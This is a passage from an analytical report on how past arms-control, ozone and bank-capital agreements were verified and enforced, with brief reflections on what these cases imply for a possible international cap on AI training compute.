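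Seismologists could reduce the error more cheaply by combining yield estimates from independent types of seismic wave. If each type alone is accurate to within a factor of two, combining two types narrows that to a factor of 1.6, and combining three narrows it to 1.5. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of the US Congress, examined the accuracy of yield estimates. According to van der Vink and Paine, it concluded that CORRTEX would be little more accurate than well-calibrated seismic stations.

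That year, each government measured one of the other's nuclear tests in a joint experiment. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The State Department declared the test legal. The Soviet news agency TASS noted that the distant seismic stations the Americans had dismissed measured it at 140 kilotons. A reading of 163 is well within CORRTEX's margin of error for a legal test, but US officials had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt.

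The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of the joint experiments with leading to ratification on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks earlier. Since 1976, the two countries had set off about 500 underground explosions under a limit that neither had ratified.

Van der Vink and Paine believe that the quarrel was mostly a pretext. The agencies that judged whether a test ban could be verified opposed further limits on testing. In 1987 members of Congress proposed placing 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government seemed willing, but the White House refused. Paine had a side in the dispute, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had put its own stations around the Soviet test site. But Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan official, gave a similar account of colleagues who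 hoped to slow the move towards a complete ban. They saw it as an advantage that CORRTEX works only on tests announced in advance, because time spent negotiating about it did nothing to prepare for a ban on all tests.

### A ban that any of 44 states can block

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has no yield threshold. Its first article forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and requires each party to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026).

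The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these were the members of the negotiating conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. The list was a rough guide to which states might one day build a bomb. Several governments, including China, Russia and Britain, also wanted to make sure the treaty would bind India, although India had said it wouldn't sign.

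This is a minimum participation clause that requires all 44 states to join, so each of them has a veto. In most treaties, a state that refuses to join is not bound, but the members are still bound to one another. Here, if any of the 44 refuses, the full treaty is not legally binding on anyone.

The United States and Russia can each keep the test ban treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed a two-thirds majority. Russia had ratified it by 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the US failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

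By September 2025 the treaty had 187 signatures and 178 ratifications (Bjertén 2025, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*). It cannot take effect until all 44 states on a fixed list ratify it, so ratifications by other states bring it no closer. Nine of the 44 were still missing, according to a joint statement from that year published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but are not among the ratifiers. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

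The supporters began building the monitoring network without waiting for the nine. A preparatory commission in Vienna, known as the CTBTO, has built most of the planned 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations filter the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than one kiloton. It also detected the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013.

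From 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear explosion. The unratified treaty may be part of the reason, since it set a standard against testing and gave any government that broke it a good chance of being caught. But the leading nuclear powers had stopped by 1996 for their own reasons, and simulations and old test data made stopping easier for them than it would have been for a newcomer.

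A ban on all explosions lowers the yield that must be measured from 150 kilotons to almost zero. In 2019, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia had probably carried out very small tests that broke the zero-yield standard, but published no evidence. Distant monitoring stations can miss explosions that small. The treaty allows on-site inspections, but only after it takes effect. Enforcement would be weak even then. *30 years later* (2026), on the Peace and Health Blog, notes that the worst a violator faces under the treaty is referral to the United Nations, where Russia, China and the United States each have a veto in the Security Council. A party can also leave with six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests".

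### What inspectors might see besides the weapons

Measuring from a distance is valuable partly because it reveals little beyond what is being measured. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is a conflict between transparency and security. Each side must show enough to prove it is complying, but the same inspection may reveal what an enemy would need to defeat it.

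In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches. The watcher offers better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it catches the other arming. Leaving out a small discount for time, the first state has no reason to cheat when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that secret work produces the weapon in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the watcher detects work that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward. *G* is how much better off a cheating state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the secret work. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

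Suppose *S* is 5, *G* is 20 and *k* is 1. The detection rate that the watcher needs then depends on how fast the other side can arm:

- If secret work has a 10% chance of success per period, detecting 11% of it is enough.
- At 20%, the watcher has to detect half.
- At 30%, it has to detect everything.

If satellites and spies alone can detect cheating at the required rate, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If they can't, the watched state has to open up. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, too much openness teaches the watcher so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If the watcher reaches that point at a detection rate of 40%, a deal is possible on the slowest of the three weapons but not on the other two. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only compliance, two states could always reach a deal, however great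 the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could safely show everything. In an appendix, they find similar results when both sides can arm.

Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. It most protected Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that had hidden the weapons and also ran his bodyguard. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed its own people on inspection teams. In recordings of Iraqi meetings, officials discuss whether a new request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior Americans took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the 2003 invasion followed.

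Better satellites made some inspections unnecessary for the United States and the Soviet Union. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, by which time each side could count the other's silos from space. Navies could likewise count one another's battleships between the world wars.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries, but this shows little about how much of that spending their theory explains. They also argue that domestic opposition to arms control matters mainly because states refuse inspections strict enough to satisfy the doubters. The dispute over the Threshold Test Ban fits this argument poorly, because the Soviet government seemed ready to accept American instruments on its territory and the doubters in Washington rejected them.

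Gan's model of an AI pause includes the cost of monitoring in money and staff, but not this danger to security.

### The missile treaty that lost both its members

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of weapon, so violations were easier to recognize than they would have been under a limit on numbers. But the missiles travelled on trucks and could move at night, so satellites alone couldn't verify the ban. In the 1980–83 talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet government refused, fearing that inspectors would learn about its permitted missiles. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to work on radar and stealth aircraft.

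The talks of 1985–87 produced a narrower arrangement. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at only one missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet political leaders came to believe that their generals were protecting themselves from embarrassment more than they were protecting military secrets.

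This agrees with the theory, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), puts more weight on such changes. According to New Books Network's summary, uncertainty caused by domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. The new inspection methods and the new leadership arrived together, so we can't tell from the treaty which mattered more.

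By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, with inspectors from each country watching the other's work. Inspections ended in 2001 under the treaty's terms, because both sides had finished destroying the missiles long before.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, 20 short of the forbidden range. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania that it said could fire cruise missiles. When Russia displayed the missile's launch canister in January 2019, the Americans stayed away, arguing that a static display could not show how far the missile could fly. The United States left the treaty on 2 August that year.

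China never belonged to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited other countries to join the ban, without success. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of US forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a member.

The Russian missile probably did more than China to end the treaty. It gave Washington legal grounds to withdraw and brought the support of the NATO allies, who would hardly have backed a withdrawal aimed only at China. China had been adding missiles for years while the United States stayed in the treaty, and American ships and aircraft could legally carry weapons of the same range. But China gave the Trump administration a reason not to try very hard to save the treaty. The United States tested a ground-launched missile of its own 16 days after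 leaving.

Countries outside the treaty may have influenced Russia as well. Vladimir Putin complained in 2007 that North Korea, India, Pakistan, Iran and others had missiles that only Russia and the United States had given up. If that was a real motive for developing the 9M729, and not an excuse, those countries helped cause Russia's cheating.

Five years passed between the public accusation and the withdrawal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is typically reluctant to act on breaches and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The delay fits this pattern, but the United States was also trying to bring Russia back into compliance, and leaving early would have freed Russia to deploy the missile openly.

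### New START and the third arsenal

New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 kept them from resuming properly. In 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency arrangements. Each country then relied on its own intelligence until the treaty expired in February 2026.

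Russia had offered to keep to the main limits afterwards. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that Washington had declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*, Russia said in October that its offer to observe the limits for one more year had received no answer. Russia in turn wants any future talks to take account of British and French weapons, and France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

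Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no negotiations on limits. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller.

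A two-party cap can be hard to agree on even when two parties hold nearly all the relevant weapons. The United States and Russia still own about 86% of the world's nuclear warheads, yet New START has not been easy to replace. One reason is that governments plan for the arsenals they expect. The Pentagon projects that China will have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, as Ozimek (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. When Russia and the United States signed New START, independent estimates put the Chinese total at around 240. An American planner who added Russia's 1,550 deployed warheads would have counted 1,790 then, compared with 2,550 using the projected Chinese force. This comparison overstates the change because not all Chinese warheads are ready to launch, but the total is clearly rising.

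A third arsenal also undermines the equality that two-party caps rest on. Two countries can agree to have the same number of warheads. But if the United States wants as many as Russia and China together, and Russia wants as many as the United States, no set of numbers satisfies both unless China has none.

The claim also fails in the other direction, because two-party limits have run into trouble when no third country mattered much. The 1964 freeze and the first missile talks broke down over verification, and the Threshold Test Ban went unratified for 16 years because of disputes in Washington. New START inspections stopped because of a pandemic and a war in Europe. The growth of China's arsenal does much more to explain why the United States turned down a simple extension of the treaty's limits. Even then, the United States had a choice, since the Chinese force projected for 2030 would still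 be smaller than the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed each side. It could have accepted another year and kept the right to leave if China's arsenal grew faster than expected.

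## The Montreal Protocol: trade restrictions that made nearly every country join

Governments designed the Montreal Protocol, a September 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, so that countries outside it would lose a good deal, whereas the nine states holding up the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty lose little by staying out. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, the Protocol began with 24 countries in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it.

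### Why a few producers could not protect the ozone layer

Ozone between 10 and 50 kilometres above the ground absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics, because these chemicals are cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. CFCs are also so stable that they reach the ozone layer intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage whichever country it comes from.

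A few rich economies used most of these chemicals in the 1980s. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study from an organization of mostly rich countries, gives the consumption of CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) in tonnes, weighted by how much ozone each destroys:

| | 1986 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 364,000 | about 0 |
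| European Community/Union | 343,000 | 39,700 |
| Japan | 135,000 | 19,700 |
| China | 46,600 | 90,900 |
| South Korea | 11,500 | 13,100 |
| India | 2,390 | 7,000 |

If the first three had halved their consumption on their own, they would have saved 421,000 tonnes a year. But many millions of people in China and India, which together had about two billion inhabitants, were becoming able to afford refrigerators. If the two countries had used 0.3 kilograms per person, a fifth of the American rate in 1986, they would have consumed 600,000 tonnes a year. That would have been 551,000 tonnes more than they used in 1986, an increase larger than the whole saving.

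A company facing limits at home could also have built a plant in a country outside the treaty and shipped back the CFCs, or refrigerators containing them. Countries new to the industry could learn the technology quickly. South Korea, for example, made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990.

### The cuts and the entry rule

The 1987 treaty covered five CFCs and three halons. Members agreed to hold CFCs at their 1986 level from mid-1989 and to halve them by 1998. The limits applied to both production and consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports (FCDO, 1990). Barrett argues in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) that limiting consumption as well reduces leakage, because non-members earn less from making the chemicals that members have stopped making.

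The treaty was to take effect once at least 11 parties had ratified it and together accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. It took effect on 1 January 1989. On the OECD's figures, the United States and the European Community made up at most 62% of the total, so they needed at least one other large consumer. The rule protected early members from having to limit their consumption almost alone. It also gave no small consumer a veto, unlike the test ban treaty, which cannot take effect until all 44 listed states ratify it.

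Members can speed up the cuts to a chemical already on the list without a new ratification, and the faster schedule binds every party six months after they agree on it. They used this power in Copenhagen in 1992 to bring forward the end of most CFC use in rich countries to the end of 1995. Adding a new chemical does require ratification, and a country that hasn't ratified the addition counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical.

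### Restrictions on trade with outsiders

From January 1990, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons from non-members, and from January 1993 they had to ban exports to non-members too. A list of products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, took effect in May 1992. Members that hadn't objected to the list then had a year to stop importing those products from non-members.

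A less visible rule gave exporting countries a reason to bring their customers into the treaty. Suppose a country made 100 tonnes of CFCs, imported 10 and exported 30, so that its consumption counted as 80 tonnes. From 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If all 30 tonnes went to non-members, its consumption would count as 110 tonnes, and to stay within its limit it would have to cut use at home or persuade those customers to join.

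The drafters considered a third restriction, on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 an expert panel advised against it, and the parties accepted the advice. The panel had concluded that nobody could detect the traces in some products, and that testing others would cost far more than it was worth.

Countries that didn't join the protocol could avoid the import bans only by meeting its limits anyway. Under the original trade rules, reproduced in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 4*, members could keep importing from a non-member if the parties found that it fully complied with the limits and had supplied the data to prove it.

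### Ten extra years and the Multilateral Fund

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person had ten extra years to comply. Under the schedule in force in 1997, they had to freeze their CFC use in 1999 and end it by 2010. The delay did little harm at first, because consumption in China, India and South Korea rose by only about 50,000 tonnes between 1986 and 1994, or 6% of the reduction in the United States, Europe and Japan. Rich countries could exceed their own production limits by up to 15% of their 1986 level to supply developing countries, which gave those countries less reason to build new plants.

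The delay and the trade rules weren't enough to persuade most developing countries to join. Apart from Mexico, very few joined before the parties met in London in 1990. India and China made clear that they would join only if they received enough money. The parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, paid for mainly by rich countries, to cover the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. These are the extra costs of switching, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant.

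The parties set the Fund at $160 million for 1991–93 and added $80 million for India and China. They then agreed on $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. By 2009, according to Policy Exchange, contributions had passed $2.5 billion. In 1997 the World Bank had $250 million of projects meant to eliminate more than 50,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, or about $5,000 a tonne. The Fund was slow to pay out, particularly in its early years.

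Membership grew quickly after London. By 1997 the treaty had 163 parties. The 24 countries still outside had about 120 million people in total, and none was a large producer or consumer of CFCs.

### Which part made countries join

Governments adopted the trade rules, the payments and the delay within a few years of one another, while industry was developing substitutes. The OECD study concludes that nobody can separate their effects on membership. The histories of particular countries still give some indication of how much each one mattered.

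The trade rules hardly mattered to the United States. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) argues that the country would have gained by making the required cuts even if no other country had. It based its decision on its own costs and benefits, and the benefits, mainly to health, were far larger. Dutch and American researchers later estimated that, by 2100, unrestricted use of CFCs would cause about 6,500 more skin cancer cases a year per million Americans than use under the treaty as amended in 1992. The rate at the time of the estimate was about 2,000.

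Sunstein argues that the United States and some other rich countries, unlike the actors in the earlier ten-actor example, had reason to protect the ozone layer even if they acted alone. This explains why the treaty had a committed core, but not why countries with few CFCs and fast-growing industries joined. He also agrees that no country could have solved the problem alone in the long run.

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade restrictions persuaded countries to join. Early estimates put its costs far above what it could expect from the Fund, and it could probably have become self-sufficient in CFCs. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mostly for the American and European markets, and it joined in 1992. Korea seems to have responded partly to the third restriction, which would have covered many of those goods. The parties dropped that restriction a year later,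 after finding that they could not enforce it.

India's decision to join shows how the restrictions and the payments worked together. India had planned to expand its CFC industry. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it signed in 1992 after its potential export market had shrunk and the parties had promised to pay for the switch away from CFCs. As in the earlier tipping calculation, each new member left outsiders with fewer countries to trade with. The Fund was critical to getting India and China to join, and their joining made this pressure much stronger for the countries still outside.

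Barrett gives most of the credit to the trade restrictions. The risk of leakage made them credible, and he points out that a sanction that works never has to be used. In his view, payments alone can do almost nothing to hold an agreement together, because they replace the problem of making rich countries cut with the problem of making them pay. The payments did make the sanctions fair, since joining left poor countries no worse off. The trade rules had hardly been tried by themselves when the parties met in London, because the first import ban had been in force for only a few months. The slow growth in membership before 1990 is therefore weak evidence that Barrett overrates the threat.

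Other accounts focus on industry and technology. In 1987, American firms sold more than $500 million of CFCs a year, and the country had $128 billion of equipment that relied on them. Industries argued they had no affordable alternative. Yet in October 1986, almost a year before the treaty, the largest American producer, DuPont, had announced that it could have substitutes on the market within five years, given the right incentives. The treaty closed the market for CFCs but created one for replacements, many of which CFC producers were best placed to make.

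The switch away from CFCs cost less than almost anyone had forecast. In 1989 DuPont expected alternatives outside its own family of chemicals to replace 32% of CFC use by 2000, and in 1993 it raised that forecast to 49%. Texas Instruments redesigned its circuit-board production so that the boards needed less cleaning, and saved more than $300,000 a year. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the danger was easy to explain to the public and that scientists agreed on its cause.

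These conditions made the treaty much easier to agree on, and Barrett calls them unusually favourable. But the treaty also helped create the substitutes. Its expert panels kept looking for alternatives, and once they found one, the parties could phase out the chemical it replaced. Companies could therefore expect a market for any better substitute they invented. Scholars still disagree about how much difference the treaty made, and *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance* notes some uncertainty over how far it sped up the fall in emissions.

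### Reports, smuggling and Russian CFCs

Compliance checks rely on figures that governments report about themselves each year, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*. These reports were often late. By August 1997, only 43 governments had submitted their data for 1996.

The parties dealt gently with members that admitted falling short. Russia, Latvia and Lithuania missed their targets after the collapse of the Soviet Union, and the parties' main response was to recommend international aid. But when Russia threatened not to comply, according to Barrett, the other parties implied that they would restrict its trade, and he believes this worked.

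Smuggling was harder to stop. Traders moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes of illegal CFCs a year in the mid-1990s, often by labelling newly made CFCs as recycled ones, which were still legal to sell. In 1997 the parties agreed to require licences for imports and exports, so that customs officers could compare the importing and exporting countries' records. Comparing records can catch CFCs that cross a border, but not those that a factory makes in secret and sells within its own country.

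### The CFC-11 emissions announced in 2018

Since 2006, countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that someone was probably producing it again.

Montzka and colleagues worked from measurements of the air at remote stations. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys roughly 2% of the world's CFC-11 each year, so without new emissions its concentration would fall at about that rate. Scientists can calculate emissions from how much more slowly it actually falls. After 2012 the decline slowed by about half, which implied that emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, give or take about 5,000 tonnes. Changes in stratospheric circulation might have accounted for up to half of the apparent rise.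 Old foam also leaks CFC-11 for decades, but they judged that this could not explain the increase.

The same measurements gave a rough location for the source. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, so the source was in the north. At a station in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to arrive together with other industrial pollutants, which pointed to eastern Asia.

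Tracing the emissions to a country took another year and different instruments. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used frequent readings from one station in South Korea and one in Japan, together with wind models, to work out where each burst of polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40–60% of the global increase. The rest remained untraced, partly because many industrial regions had no suitable station nearby.

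Air samples could not identify individual factories. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had sent investigators to Chinese foam makers soon after the first study. In July 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. So three decades after the treaty, some companies still had an incentive to use the banned chemical even though substitutes existed.

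China's government inspected foam factories and closed illegal plants. No country restricted trade with China, and nobody has shown that its government knew of the production beforehand. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their 2008–12 level. The timing suggests that exposure and the inspections ended most of the production, though atmospheric measurements cannot show which mattered more.

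The world therefore learned of the breach about five years after it began, and learned where most of it was happening a year after that. It learned of some of the companies only because people went and asked. Treaty members can often act before they know everything. Once they knew the region, they could press the one government with authority over the factories, and that government could send inspectors where foreigners couldn't go.

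### What carries over to compute

Like CFCs, chips are traded between countries and made mostly in a few places, but they are much harder to make. South Korea made about half of its own ozone-depleting chemicals by 1990 and could probably have made the rest, while a country cut off from advanced chips would probably need many years to replace them. If the main suppliers belonged to a compute agreement, its members could deny outsiders chips they badly wanted, a possibility covered in a later section on chip controls.

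Governments could also copy the protocol's entry rule by agreeing that a compute cap begins only when the countries that have joined hold, say, two thirds of the world's AI chips. They could copy the exemption for countries that comply without joining, if those countries let inspectors check their data centres.

The trade rules would be less useful against what outsiders sell. A refrigerator containing CFCs is easy to recognize, but customs officers would have no practical way to tell whether software was written with the help of an unlawfully trained model, just as they cannot readily tell whether a circuit board was cleaned with a CFC solvent. Members could refuse access to a model that its developer offers openly, but much of the benefit might still reach their markets inside other products.

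A ten-year delay for latecomers would also be far riskier for AI than it was for CFCs. China's extra CFCs in the early 1990s offset only a small part of other countries' cuts. But if an exempt country trained even one model above the cap, it could defeat an agreement meant to prevent such models from existing.

Training also leaves no comparable trace in the air. Montzka and colleagues could measure the world's total CFC-11 emissions without anyone's permission and compare them with what governments had reported. The nearest equivalent for compute is to compare the number of chips made with the number owners have declared. A gap would show that chips were missing but not who had them, much as the first CFC-11 study revealed unreported emissions without identifying who was responsible. But chipmakers could falsify their production figures, and even a full count would not reveal what the declared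 chips were computing. The section on a worldwide limit discusses the separate problem of finding hidden data centres.

Training above a compute cap has no obvious substitute either. People used CFCs to keep food cold or clean circuit boards, and other chemicals could do both. A developer that wants to train above a cap usually wants the more capable model that the cap is meant to prevent. A way to build that model with less compute would be a substitute for the developer, but it would also let people who had stayed under the limit build a dangerous model.

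## Bank capital rules: from a deal between two countries to a world standard

A worldwide rule on bank safety began with two countries, whereas the Montreal Protocol could not take effect until countries with two thirds of world consumption had joined. In January 1987 the United States and Britain proposed a common minimum for their banks' capital, and by the end of that year ten other countries had agreed to a modified version. In a study of the negotiations, Quillin writes that more than 100 countries had put the resulting accord into practice by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism.

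### What capital does and why it costs money

A bank's capital is roughly the amount it can lose before its depositors lose anything. Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans, using $92 from depositors and other lenders and $8 from its shareholders, so its capital ratio is 8%. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the bank has $95 of loans and owes $92, which leaves $3 of capital. A bank that started with $4 of capital would owe $96 and be insolvent after the same loss.

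Shareholders take the first losses, so they expect a higher return than depositors. If depositors get 5% a year and shareholders expect 15%, the first bank has to earn $5.80 a year on every $100 of loans and the second only $5.40. On a loan of $100 million, the second bank could charge $400,000 a year less. The gap shrinks if shareholders accept a lower return from the safer bank, but if a government raises its minimum alone, its banks still risk losing business to foreign banks. *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) gives a similar example and argues that governments had often loosened their rules to give their own banks a cost advantage.

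Bank capital rules differed widely in the mid-1980s. According to the Bank of England's *International Financial Regulation and Stability*, American banks needed total capital of 6% of their assets by 1985, while the ratio in Japan was 4%. The two countries also defined capital differently.

### The deal between Washington and London

In the 1980s, Mexico, Argentina and Brazil became unable to service their loans from the nine largest American banks. Those loans equaled 140% of the banks' own capital. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, Congress agreed to give $8.4 billion to the International Monetary Fund, which would lend to the debtors so that they could keep paying the banks. In return, Congress demanded higher capital requirements for American banks. The banks objected that they were already struggling against foreign competitors, especially Japanese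 ones, and Congress linked the higher requirements to an international agreement.

In January 1986 American regulators published a plan to make banks hold more capital against riskier business. Most commenters supported the idea in principle, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (1987), but many warned that foreign banks without such a rule could undercut them. That autumn the regulators put the plan aside and began talks with the Bank of England, which already had a risk-based rule. The two sides announced a joint proposal on 8 January 1987.

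The Bank of England and Federal Reserve Board's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) sorted assets into five groups, with risk weights from 0% to 100%. A loan to a company counted in full, and a short-term loan to another bank counted for a quarter. Each country kept some exceptions. Britain gave government-guaranteed export loans a weight of zero, while the United States gave comparable loans 25%. The regulators acknowledged that the capital ratio left out some dangers, such as operational failures, and did not distinguish strong companies from weak ones. They had not yet chosen the minimum ratio.

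The two countries were also reluctant to apply the rule on their own. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) expressed hope that Japan and other rich countries would follow. Lichtenstein (1988), in *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*, explains that American agencies put off their final decision until more countries joined. Tamura (2005), in *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation*, quotes the president of the Bank of Boston complaining that the deal left out Japan, home to seven of the world's ten largest banks. Two countries were enough to write the rule, but applying it only there did little about the competition that had made American banks resist it.

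### Why Japan joined

Japanese banks did more than a third of all international lending, and they suspected that the proposal was meant to slow their growth. But they depended on New York and London. The Bank of England's *Japanese banks in London* reports that their share of bank assets in London rose from 8% to a quarter in the decade to September 1987. Tamura found that they saw the proposal as a real threat to shut them out of both markets, which would have been disastrous for their international business. They decided to bargain for better terms.

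London would also have lost a lot of business by shutting the banks out, so the threat may have been weaker than they feared. But regulators have milder options, such as refusing permission for new branches. The United States later used the accord as a standard for judging foreign banks. The Federal Reserve Board and US Treasury's *Capital Equivalency Report* (1992) compared capital standards, as a 1991 law required.

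Tamura also summarizes an explanation by the political scientist Beth Simmons that doesn't involve a threat. Banks under weaker rules than New York's and London's risked looking unsafe to customers and lenders, so their regulators had a reason to copy the stricter rule. This may better explain why the accord spread to countries whose banks did little business in either city. Such pressure can also spread a rule to places it doesn't suit. Ward (2002) argued that the next accord was wrong for developing countries, but that they had little choice but to adopt at least part of it.

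The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from 12 countries that meets in Switzerland, took up the proposal in April 1987. The Spectator (1987) reported that Britain's European partners were cross that they had heard about the deal only when it happened. Japan's main demand was that banks be allowed to count unrealised gains, the rise in value of shares they had bought and still held, as capital. The American and British representatives objected that share prices were too volatile, and the German regulators opposed any widening of the definition of capital.

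In June, Japanese officials pointed out a flaw in the proposed formula to a visiting American delegation. The formula made Japanese banks look weaker than American and British ones, yet the rating agency Moody's gave nine Japanese banks its highest grade and rated BankAmerica, one of the largest American banks, below investment grade. The Americans partly gave way, and the final terms let banks count 45% of their unrealised gains as a second, lower-quality tier of capital, whereas Japan's own rules had counted 70%.

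The committee published the terms in December 1987. In July 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Central bankers from the Group of 10* (1988), central bankers endorsed a minimum of 8%, which each country had to put into force by the end of 1992. The accord applied the 8% to assets after weighting them for risk, as in this example of a bank with $100 of assets:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
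|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of rich-country governments | $30 | 0% | $0 |
| Loans to rich-country banks | $20 | 20% | $4 |
| Mortgages | $20 | 50% | $10 |
| Loans to companies | $30 | 100% | $30 |
| Total | $100 | | $44 |

This bank would need 8% of $44, or $3.52 of capital. If it lent the whole $100 to companies, it would need $8.

### A common danger or a cost for foreign banks

Kapstein explains the accord as a response to a danger that many countries shared. In his account, new financial products had made national rules largely ineffective, regulators had learned more about the risks, and the United States and Britain led the others to an agreement. He drew on interviews with Federal Reserve officials and on the Basel Committee's studies of new kinds of business. Figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York support his explanation. At the ten largest American banks, one kind of guarantee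 that US capital rules did not systematically cover grew from 7.6% of total assets at the end of 1981 to 11.6% by mid-1985. France had introduced a risk-related rule in 1979 and Britain in 1980, well before the United States pressed other countries to act.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American politicians sought an international rule to settle a conflict at home. Congress wanted safer banks, the banks didn't want to bear the cost alone, and an international rule would shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. The dispute over the $8.4 billion supports this view. Oatley and Nabors conclude that the accord offered no joint gains, and that the other countries agreed only after the United States used its power over financial markets to rule out keeping things as they were.

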